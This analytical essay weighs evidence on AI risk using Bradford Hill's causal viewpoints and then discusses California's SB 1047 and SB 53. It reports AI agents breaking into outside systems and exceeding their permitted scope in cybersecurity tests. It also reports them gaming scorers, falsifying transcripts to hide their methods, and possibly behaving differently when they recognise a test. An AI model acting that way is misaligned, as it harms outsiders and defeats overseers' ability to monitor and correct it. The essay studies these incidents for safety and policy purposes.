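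Some of the AI figures look just as strong. Mythos 5 acted outside its permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). That leaves one such run among the 79 by the other six models:

(9 ÷ 43) / (1 ÷ 79) ≈ 17

A ratio of 17 is weaker evidence here than it would be in a study of smoking. Cornfield could dismiss Fisher's gene because hardly any gene would be so unevenly distributed between smokers and non-smokers. Every copy of Mythos 5 has had the same training, so any quirk of that training is present in all of its runs and may be absent from all runs of other models. A hidden factor distributed like that can produce a ratio of any size. The comparison shows that something about Mythos 5 mattered, but it can't show whether that was its ability, its persistence or an accident of how Anthropic trained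 it.

Serious incidents are also very rare in absolute terms. Anthropic searched a large body of records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. Claude found four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. As with cholera, a low overall rate is compatible with a strong effect in particular conditions, but it means the 9-in-43 figure doesn't describe AI agents in general.

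For the catastrophe claim there is no ratio to calculate. We'd need to compare how often humanity dies out with and without advanced AI.

Consistency means that different people have observed the association in different places, circumstances and times. Hill warned that repeating a study can repeat its mistake. Suppose researchers ask hospital patients about recent domestic crises, and compare people who have perforated ulcers with people who have hernias. A man whose wife has just left him still has to go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia repair. Each repeat of the study will therefore find more crises among the ulcer patients, whether or not crises cause ulcers.

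Misconduct by AI agents is consistent in that it has been seen in more than one company's agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. The cases come from all the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The gravest cases are less independent of one another. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by a single partner, which told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when it was in fact online, so they are closer to one repeated finding than to four separate ones.

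Reports from the public have increased too, but they are hard to interpret. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* (2026) describes a review of more than 180,000 transcripts that identified 698 incidents of apparent scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Credible incidents rose 4.9-fold, while online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold. If reports rise in proportion to discussion, the remaining increase is about threefold, and people were probably also using agents more. Nobody can convert the reports into a rate without knowing how often people used agents.

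Extinction can't recur, so the catastrophe claim could never meet the demand for consistency. Hill was willing to judge a unique event, though. Among about a thousand nickel refiners in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer over ten years, when he would have expected one such death. He had no parallel investigation and no known carcinogen, but he still thought the evidence proved a grave hazard. Unlike the catastrophe claim, his conclusion was based on deaths that had already happened.

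The refiners also illustrate specificity, which means that the harm is confined to particular people and takes a particular form. Their extra deaths came from cancers of the lung and nose among men employed in the chemical processes, and deaths from other causes were about as common as expected. Hill thought specificity was strong evidence where it existed but warned against insisting on it, because one cause can produce several diseases. Milk, for example, can carry scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid.

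The serious AI incidents are fairly specific. They occurred in cybersecurity tests, where the agents' job was to break into systems, and often after the permitted route had failed. Some of AISI's challenges mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and in 7 of the 10 runs in which Mythos 5 received such instructions, it tried the forbidden route anyway. This pattern suggests that the incidents occurred because some agents keep going when they have no permitted way to finish a task. It also makes the incidents weaker evidence about agents that write reports or book flights, although METR's catalogue includes milder misconduct in other kinds of work.

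Few causes have only one effect, so *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) suggests the more practical test of looking for an association where there shouldn't be one. An AI researcher could change something irrelevant, such as the name of the company that owns the target. If the agents then misbehaved more often, some unnoticed difference between the runs would be distorting the results.

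### Temporality and gradient

Temporality means the cause comes before the effect. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, a recent paper that applies all nine viewpoints, says Hill made this the one indispensable requirement. Hill did not say this in his lecture, but it is hard to see how a causal claim could hold without it.

The order of events in the Hugging Face case is clear in outline. OpenAI started the tests on 8 July, agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, the message board appeared that evening, and the attack began on 11 July. But the records have a weakness that Doll and Hill's hospital files did not, because the agents had been researching how to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, too few to change the order of events.

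The catastrophe claim passes this test without earning anything by it. Every forecast puts the cause before the effect.

Hill's fifth viewpoint, biological gradient, is that harm increases with exposure, as lung cancer deaths rose with the number of cigarettes smoked a day. For AI, the obvious equivalent of dose is capability, and the worrying pattern would be more capable systems misbehaving more. Hadshar found early signs of this in 2023. Larger language models gave more sycophantic answers and were more likely to express a desire to avoid being shut down. In another experiment, on agents with badly specified goals, the more capable agents strayed further from their designers' intentions, and sometimes the change was sudden.

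In AISI's July runs, Mythos 5 acted outside its permitted scope in about 21% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3% (1 of 35). If Mythos 5 is the more capable model, the difference is in the direction that people who fear more capable AI would predict. But the comparison is rough, because any two different figures make a gradient and the models also differ in their training. Shimonovich and colleagues think epidemiologists trust gradients too much even with better data, since a hidden factor that rises with the dose will also produce one.

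On 23 October 2026 AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum, both found that newer models showed the behaviour far less than Mythos 5 had. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, but AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models were being careful because they recognised the test.

This disagreement matters more than either set of figures, because the drop in measured misconduct could come from successful training or from models getting better at spotting tests. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic reported that an earlier version, Mythos Preview, had privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, and more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos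 Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Bengio and colleagues also found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

A deeper problem is that a gradient is a poor test of the catastrophe claim if the danger has a threshold. Columbia University's *Problems with using criteria for casual inference*, a teaching page based on a textbook by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, points out that a cause with a threshold won't show a steady rise. Some versions of the catastrophe argument assume a threshold, because they expect a system to behave well until it is strong enough to win. On those versions, neither a rise nor a fall in misconduct would be much evidence about the final outcome.

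### Plausibility and coherence

Plausibility means that the suspected cause could produce the effect, as far as anyone knows. Hill thought it helpful but did not require it, because what seems plausible depends on the knowledge of the day. He quoted a prize-winning nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd for a passenger on an emigrant ship to blame vermin for his typhus, although lice do spread the disease.

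The incident claim does well here. Developers reward AI systems for passing tests, and programs have exploited loopholes in their scoring since long before the boat-racing game. The Hugging Face agents worked out within hours how to produce the right answers. They then assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them, and much of what followed was an attempt to hide their method. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check.

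Most of the support for the catastrophe claim comes under plausibility. According to the theory of power-seeking, almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid interference. At Hugging Face, agents did use other people's computers and one another's labour as means to an end, roughly as the theory describes. But their goal was a passing score in a test that OpenAI had set them, and they don't seem to have sought lasting control of anything. This looks like the old problem of gaming a score, with far greater skill and much less regard for outsiders. It supports the step from badly specified goals to harmful means, but not the further step to permanent human disempowerment.

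According to the Columbia page, Rothman considers plausibility too subjective. The AI debate supports his view, since people who have read the same arguments about power-seeking arrive at very different probabilities.

Coherence is similar to plausibility but weaker. It requires that a causal explanation not seriously conflict with established facts about the subject. The incident claim fits the long record of gamed objectives. The catastrophe claim doesn't conflict with anything known either, but this gives it little support, because it concerns systems more capable than present ones and hardly any fact about present systems could conflict with it. Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, for example, but the fact that humanity has survived this use is no evidence against the claim.

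### Experiment and analogy

Hill thought that experiments might give the strongest support for a cause. An experiment could test whether an illness becomes less common when workers breathe less dust or smokers give up cigarettes. Hill usually had to wait for someone else to make such a change, but AI researchers can run the same model hundreds of times and change one condition at a time.

Researchers have barely begun to test what caused the worst incidents. METR wants outside investigators to run the models involved and examine their training data, to trace misconduct to particular features of training or deployment. Until somebody does so, the idea that impossible tasks drive agents to attack outsiders will remain a good guess. AISI has responded to its own incident by cutting off internet access in similar tests. The change should prevent further attacks on real targets, but its success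 wouldn't show whether agents would still attempt them.

Some of the experimental evidence is reassuring. AISI gave three Anthropic models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5) opportunities to sabotage AI safety research and found no instance of sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes how the team varied the purpose of the research, the model's freedom of action and whether it faced replacement. The team also checked that the models couldn't reliably tell the test material from records of real use, which partly answers the worry that models behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI still warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. The results count against the idea that capable models undermine people whenever they get the chance, but all three models are older than Mythos 5, and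 good behaviour in research tasks doesn't contradict bad behaviour in hacking tasks.

A randomised trial that Hong and others reported in February 2026 also went against some expectations. It found no clear overall benefit when novices used AI models from mid-2025 for laboratory biology. Its design was better than anything behind the July findings because it assigned the AI at random. But the trial was about people misusing AI, which is a different route to catastrophe from losing control of it, and newer models might help more. Citing the trial against fears of losing control is the same mistake as citing Hugging Face as evidence about bioweapons.

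Experiments can test many of the earlier steps in the catastrophe claim, but not the last one, because the test itself could cause the catastrophe. For the same reason, nobody should make a mirror bacterium to see what it does.

Analogy is the last viewpoint and the least popular. Hill said that after thalidomide and rubella, doctors should accept slighter evidence that another drug or virus could harm a pregnancy. He was comparing one drug or virus with another, whereas the usual analogies for AI catastrophe, such as ground sloths meeting human hunters, compare things with very little in common. The closest analogy is between today's agents and future ones, and the dispute is over whether it holds. Shimonovich and colleagues found limited use for analogy, and for coherence, even in ordinary epidemiology.

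### What has changed since 2023

Hadshar's review is a useful record of the evidence before any of this happened, when there was no public example of power-seeking and her interviewees relied mainly on conceptual arguments. One interviewee said the best objection they had heard from clever people was that conceptual arguments are weaker evidence than governments normally use for expensive policies, and agreed with it. Hadshar acknowledged that she had interviewed no sceptics.

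One interviewee said there was a lack of examples of real power-seeking because systems weren't yet goal-directed enough, and expected more capable systems to be somewhat more goal-directed. By July 2026 agents were pursuing a shared project for days, delegating work and accepting failure in their own tasks to gather information for the group. The prediction was vague but correct in direction, and the interviewee made it three years earlier, so it can't have been fitted to these incidents.

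Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went much further, writing that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported. She was describing how closely the incident resembled a takeover, not the probability of one. The incident may also have lacked the difficult part of a takeover, since the agents had no apparent plan to keep what they took and most of their activity died away once their runs ended.

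How far should July 2026 move someone who gave the catastrophe claim a 10% probability? That depends on how surprising the incidents would be if the claim were false. A sceptic could fairly say that hacking agents with their filters off were always likely to hack the wrong thing. Suppose that incidents like these would have occurred by now with a probability of 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.6 if it isn't (both numbers are invented):

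1:9 × (0.9 / 0.6) = 1.5:9, a probability of about 14%

If the incidents were less likely in a safe world, with a probability of 0.3, the result is 25%. In both cases the incidents are evidence for the catastrophe claim but fall well short of establishing it. Someone who started at 0.1% would end at 0.15% or 0.3%.

### How independent the evidence is

People who make the case for AI catastrophe usually draw on theory, laboratory tests, incidents and surveys of experts. These kinds of evidence overlap a good deal more than the studies of smoking did. Triangulation made the smoking evidence so strong because each kind of study had different biases.

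The incidents are mostly laboratory tests that went wrong. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a benchmark, and AISI's 19 actions and all four of Anthropic's incidents came from evaluations. They involve the same kind of task, the same practice of switching off safeguards, and the same few models. GPT-5.6 Sol took part at both OpenAI and AISI, and Mythos 5 caused most of the trouble at AISI and one of Anthropic's incidents.

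The cases within an incident are also not independent of one another. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a handful of models, and they exchanged ideas and assigned each other work, so for most purposes they count as one event. Even in AISI's runs, one agent left behind login details that agents in later runs found and used.

The investigators overlap too. METR compiled the catalogue of 44 incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment that depended on cooperation from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It then investigated the Hugging Face incident and is due to review AISI's. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues admit that some of their judgement calls took account of the risk of discouraging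 companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

They also couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts in their six days on OpenAI's premises, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. Anthropic similarly used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude. People can check the main findings against the messages the agents left behind, so this doesn't make those findings doubtful. But if an AI system overlooks a certain kind of misconduct, several investigations that rely on it could report less misconduct than there was.

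Surveys add less evidence than their size suggests. The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey about extremely bad outcomes had no observations that others lacked, and many had presumably heard the theoretical argument, so their answers mostly show how persuasive they found it. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. The result depends, too, on who counts as an expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, AI experts thought extinction much more likely than the superforecasters did.

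Some of the biases work in opposite directions. Models that recognise tests will make laboratory results look too reassuring, and companies have commercial reasons to play down what their systems do. Public reports probably exaggerate, because people share the strangest conversations and leave out the context. When the institute that ran a test, the company that built the model and outside investigators all describe serious misconduct, no single bias can explain their agreement. The incident claim therefore has good support from partly independent sources.

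It seems fair to count two lines of evidence for the catastrophe claim. The first is the theory, which the surveys repeat. The second is what researchers have seen agents do, in tests and in incidents that began as tests. Treating theory, surveys, tests and incidents as four lines counts the same evidence about twice. An IPCC author would probably still call the two lines limited evidence with low agreement.

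### The viewpoints that need an exposed population

Six of Hill's viewpoints (strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, gradient and experiment) require records of what happened to a group exposed to the suspected cause. No such group exists for AI systems that nobody has built, so the catastrophe claim can rest only on plausibility, coherence and analogy. These are the viewpoints that Hill wouldn't insist on or that later epidemiologists have found least useful.

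People who take the catastrophe claim seriously can answer that it hasn't failed Hill's test, because the test doesn't apply to it. Hill wrote his list for associations that somebody had already observed. At the start of the lecture, he also said that general knowledge is sometimes enough to identify a hazard. Doctors who know that a chemical is toxic can suspect that it endangers factory workers before any of them falls ill. The warning about mirror bacteria rests on that sort of knowledge.

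Sceptics can answer that each viewpoint is meant to catch a particular mistake, such as a coincidence, a biased comparison or a hidden common cause. If nobody can apply most of the viewpoints, whatever the reason, the mistakes they would catch are still possible. Sceptics can add that doctors already understood Hill's toxic chemical, whereas AI researchers have no settled theory of how a system's training determines its goals.

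The sceptics are right that the claim isn't established, and their opponents are right that the missing evidence doesn't make catastrophe less likely. But only the last step of the argument, the catastrophe itself, can be excused from direct evidence. Researchers can study existing systems to learn whether agents misbehave more as they become more capable, and whether better training stops them or only teaches them to spot a test. The exposed population is the millions of runs that companies already record, so the evidence critics ask for on these questions can be collected.

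| Viewpoint | Needs an exposed population? | Present agents sometimes take harmful, unauthorised actions | Future AI has a substantial chance of causing extinction or a comparable disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Yes | Mythos 5 went out of scope about 17 times as often as the other models, but a quirk of its training could explain that | Nothing to compare |
| Consistency | Yes | Good across developers; the gravest cases come from similar tests | Extinction can't recur |
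| Specificity | Yes | Serious cases cluster in cybersecurity tests | No pattern of harm to examine |
| Temporality | Yes | Clear in outline, from records that agents partly falsified | True of every forecast, so no support |
| Gradient | Yes | One rough comparison of two models; newer models misbehaved less, for disputed reasons | Testable only for the earlier steps |
| Plausibility | No | Strong, because gaming a score is a familiar problem | A disputed theory, with some support from the incidents |
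| Coherence | No | Fits the earlier record | No conflict with known facts, but few facts could conflict with it |
| Experiment | Yes | Causes mostly untested; no sabotage found in three older models | Possible for the earlier steps, too dangerous for the last |
| Analogy | No | Hardly needed | Weak |

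## California's SB 1047: how much evidence a law should need

In August 2024, almost two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent disasters that no AI system had yet caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, and he and other opponents objected that it was not based on evidence. Their objection raises the question of how much evidence a government needs before it requires companies to address a risk.

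### What the bill required

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines the "critical harm" that developers would have had to guard against. The definition covers human extinction and also far smaller disasters. It includes mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also includes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

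Developers would have had to take these steps:

1. Before training a model, protect it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure.
2. Before releasing it, assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
3. Take reasonable care to add safeguards, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
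4. Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

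An early draft set a much harder test than the final bill. According to the legislative tracker LegiPlex, the test was whether a developer could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. Showing this would have been almost as hard as proving the claim that a model would cause a catastrophe. The final bill required reasonable care, so nobody had to prove that a model was safe or dangerous.

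### The objections about evidence

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, raised two objections about evidence in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, while the bill was still before the legislature (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons, whereas misinformation and discrimination were already doing harm. She also wrote that nobody had standardised tests that could show with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, and that the federal guidance the bill relied on didn't exist yet.

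Her first objection is about how likely the disaster is, and her second is about whether the law would prevent it. The second seems stronger, because even someone convinced of the danger could doubt a law that depends on tests nobody has developed.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, said the bill addressed tangible dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, and denied that it was about existential risk. For evidence he pointed to worried national security experts, a biologist who expected AI models to be able to create novel pathogens soon, and documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic named weapons as a potential threat from their own models. This was mostly expert opinion about a trend, and the later trial with laboratory novices suggests that some of it may have been premature. But Lofgren had asked for evidence of harm,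 which for mass casualties is available only after they occur.

Wiener responded to the objection about missing standards by saying that the federal standards agency had already published a detailed draft, and that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. The final bill required developers only to consider such guidance. This made the bill easier to comply with but did not improve the tests.

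Newsom's position was more complicated than Lofgren's. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he insisted that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and objected that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He was asking for measurements of what AI can do and a projection of where the trend leads. This is much fairer than Tyler Cowen's demand for a tested model of extinction, because researchers can meet it before any disaster happens.

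Newsom also criticised the bill's focus on the largest models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems. His point about smaller models implies that the bill should have covered more. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he rejected any suggestion that it had no empirical basis.

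By vetoing the bill, Newsom also gave up records that would have been useful for the analysis he wanted. The bill would have made developers test their largest models and keep records that others could check.

### What the states enacted instead

After the veto, Newsom said he would work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another bill about the most powerful AI models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. The details below come from the text of SB 1047 and from the copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

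| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Models that took over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties or, in some cases, $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
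| Dangerous models | Developers must not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Large developers must publish and follow their own plan for managing the risk |
| Tests | Records that outsiders could use to repeat them | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Independent audits | Every year | None, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
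| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

SB 53 had somewhat more evidence behind it. Its findings cite a report by Newsom's experts and advances in what models can do. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had also both raised their assessments of the biological risk from their models. But the legislature wrote only that there was "concern" that advanced systems "could" have dangerous capabilities. It kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised. It also listed a model's evasion of its developer's control among the catastrophic risks, a risk that SB 1047's definition of critical harm had not named.

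The later law passed mainly because it required less than SB 1047. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and the compulsory audits, which it could have kept if better evidence had been the main reason Newsom changed his mind. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the legislature weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

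New York and Illinois followed. The three states' laws are very similar, except that Illinois requires audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audits restore one of the main parts of SB 1047, but they don't begin until 2028, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The governor of Illinois signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the attack can't have been a reason for the law.

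SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report that attack. Nobody was hurt, which rules out most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether agents trying to fool a scorer meet each of those conditions. SB 1047's definition was broader, including any behaviour a user hadn't requested that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

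The evidence from 2026 may still lead to stricter rules. According to a California State Senate press release, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called recent behaviour by AI models a "warning shot" and asked the leading companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. In November 2026 California published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Governments similarly tightened the rules on CFCs as the evidence improved.

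Congress could interrupt this. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a federal bill that would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. One of the bill's sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive.

### Waiting for evidence or requiring it

Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued for caution about regulation in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They said policymakers should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" measures. They also wanted more research on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. SB 1047 partly took marginal risk into account, since it didn't count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably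 find elsewhere.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is itself biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Many effects on society are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and past performance may give no warning of an unprecedented failure. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. Governments that act only on existing evidence will tend to neglect the harms that are hardest to study.

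Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is procedural. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce information. To get better evidence, they propose 15 goals for process rules, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

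SB 1047 consisted mostly of process rules, but it also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 kept many of the process rules and dropped the ban. Supporters of evidence-based policy now also want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and monitor harm afterwards. The two sides therefore largely agree about transparency, but they still disagree about what a government may forbid while there is little evidence.

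Casper and colleagues slightly understate the drawbacks of process rules. They call the downside of making companies register their models practically negligible, which is plausible, but yearly outside audits are more of a burden. Required tests can also mislead people. If models detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a law could produce hundreds of pages of reassuring results that are a poor guide to how the models behave in real use.

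They also answer the worry that reporting rules will lead to heavier regulation. If that happens, they say, it will be because policymakers found the reported information persuasive. That's a good answer but an incomplete one, because rules can also outlast the reasons for them, as some of the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA did. SB 53 at least requires a state department to review the evidence every year and recommend changes to how the law defines the models and developers it covers.

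### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Industries have often tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. Casper and colleagues print three similar-sounding quotations without names and invite readers to guess which is about AI. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from a letter about SB 1047 that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom.

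But the evidence was very different in each case, and the same words can be an excuse in one decade and an accurate description in another. By 1965 the Surgeon General's committee had called for action on smoking. In 1990 the IPCC couldn't yet attribute the observed warming to people, so Singer's doubts were partly fair. In 2024 nobody had recorded a death from a weapon that AI helped to create.

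A company that would lose money from regulation will probably ask for more evidence whether or not the risk is real. Its doubts are therefore little evidence that the product is safe, and having a motive to raise them is little evidence that the product is dangerous. It is better to judge a doubt by checking it, as researchers could check Joseph Berkson's doubt about the smoking studies by following the participants for longer.

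The historical examples in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and the warnings about all four were right. Recombinant DNA would have been a counterexample, because the people who thought its danger was exaggerated turned out to be correct.

AI companies also differ somewhat from tobacco companies, because some of their leaders say publicly that their products might cause a catastrophe. Wiener used their statements as evidence for his bill. Other critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger. The philosopher Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial which claimed that talk of an all-powerful AI helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. If commercial motives can explain both the warnings and the doubts, we can't use those motives to decide which to believe.

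Conflicts of interest still matter, and readers had a right to know about them. Five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it didn't disclose, according to Casper and colleagues, and one of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. The article later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but that didn't identify them. These ties don't make the principle that costly rules need good evidence any more or less reasonable.

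### How the cost of a mistake changes the standard

The problem of inductive risk arises in medicine and law as well as in climate science. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, compares emergency rooms with courts. Doctors treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because sending home someone with a real heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts demand more evidence, letting some guilty people go free so that they convict fewer innocent ones. A doctor and a judge can be equally uncertain and still be right to demand different amounts of evidence.

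Price uses the same reasoning to argue that a warning needs less evidence to be taken seriously when the stakes are high. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold could damage the seals in its rockets, and managers overruled them. NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

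Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. This limit is hard to apply because nobody has said what in AI would count as one flight. It also leaves out what people would lose by not building the technology. The principle is a more convincing reason to investigate a risk than to pass any particular law.

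Bradford Hill also considered the consequences of acting. At the end of his 1965 lecture, which Rosner (2015) discusses, he said that "relatively slight evidence" might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness. "Fair evidence" could justify replacing an industrial oil that probably caused cancer, because a mistake would do little injustice. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up smoking or burn a fuel they disliked in their homes. He added that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this doesn't free us to postpone action that seems necessary given what we know.

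By Hill's reasoning, SB 53 needs about as much evidence as replacing a suspected carcinogenic oil in a workplace, since large developers can comply mostly by writing things down and doing what they said they would. A halt to training more capable models would need much stronger evidence, as would forcing a whole country to change its heating. SB 1047 fell between the two, because its burden would have been modest for a developer whose models passed their tests but heavy for one that had to hold back a product worth billions.

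### A threshold for acting

Some arithmetic makes this more precise. Suppose that a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion (the numbers are only an illustration). The measure pays for itself on average if:

probability of disaster × ½ × $1,000 billion > $1 billion

probability of disaster > 0.2%

Someone who gives the disaster a 1% chance should therefore support the measure, because it would save $5 billion on average. So a claim can justify a law even if it falls far short of the climate standard.

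More generally, the threshold is the cost of the measure divided by the loss it would prevent, where that loss is the size of the disaster multiplied by the share of the risk that the measure removes. The result depends heavily on that share:

| Cost of the measure | Share of the risk it removes | Probability above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Half | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | A tenth | 1% |
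| $1 billion | A hundredth | 10% |
| $100 billion | Half | 20% |

Lofgren's objection about missing tests belongs in the second column. If no test can identify a dangerous model, a law that relies on testing may remove almost none of the risk, and then even a high probability of disaster wouldn't justify it. Newsom's "false sense of security" would be worse, because a law that made people careless could increase the risk. Supporters of AI regulation spend a lot of time defending their estimates of the probability of disaster, but they often have less evidence that a given rule would work.

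### Unknown and tiny probabilities

One objection to the calculation is that nobody knows the probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor say about AI. Price replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing is one of the options.

It also helps that the calculation doesn't need an exact probability, only which side of the threshold it falls on. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of extinction, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts, are both above 0.2%, so both groups should support the $1 billion measure if they think it would halve the risk. If it would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 1% and the two groups should disagree. (A trillion-dollar disaster is also more likely than extinction, so these estimates are on the low side for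 this purpose.)

This doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because we can't use a probability estimate with no reliable basis to tell which side of a threshold we are on. But a government that rejects the measure is still acting as if the probability were below the threshold or the measure didn't work, and it has no better basis for assuming either.

The other objection is that the same arithmetic could justify almost anything. If the disaster were a million times as costly, the threshold would fall from 0.2% to one in 500 million. Anyone could then block any technology by describing a bad enough outcome that nobody can rule out. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet.

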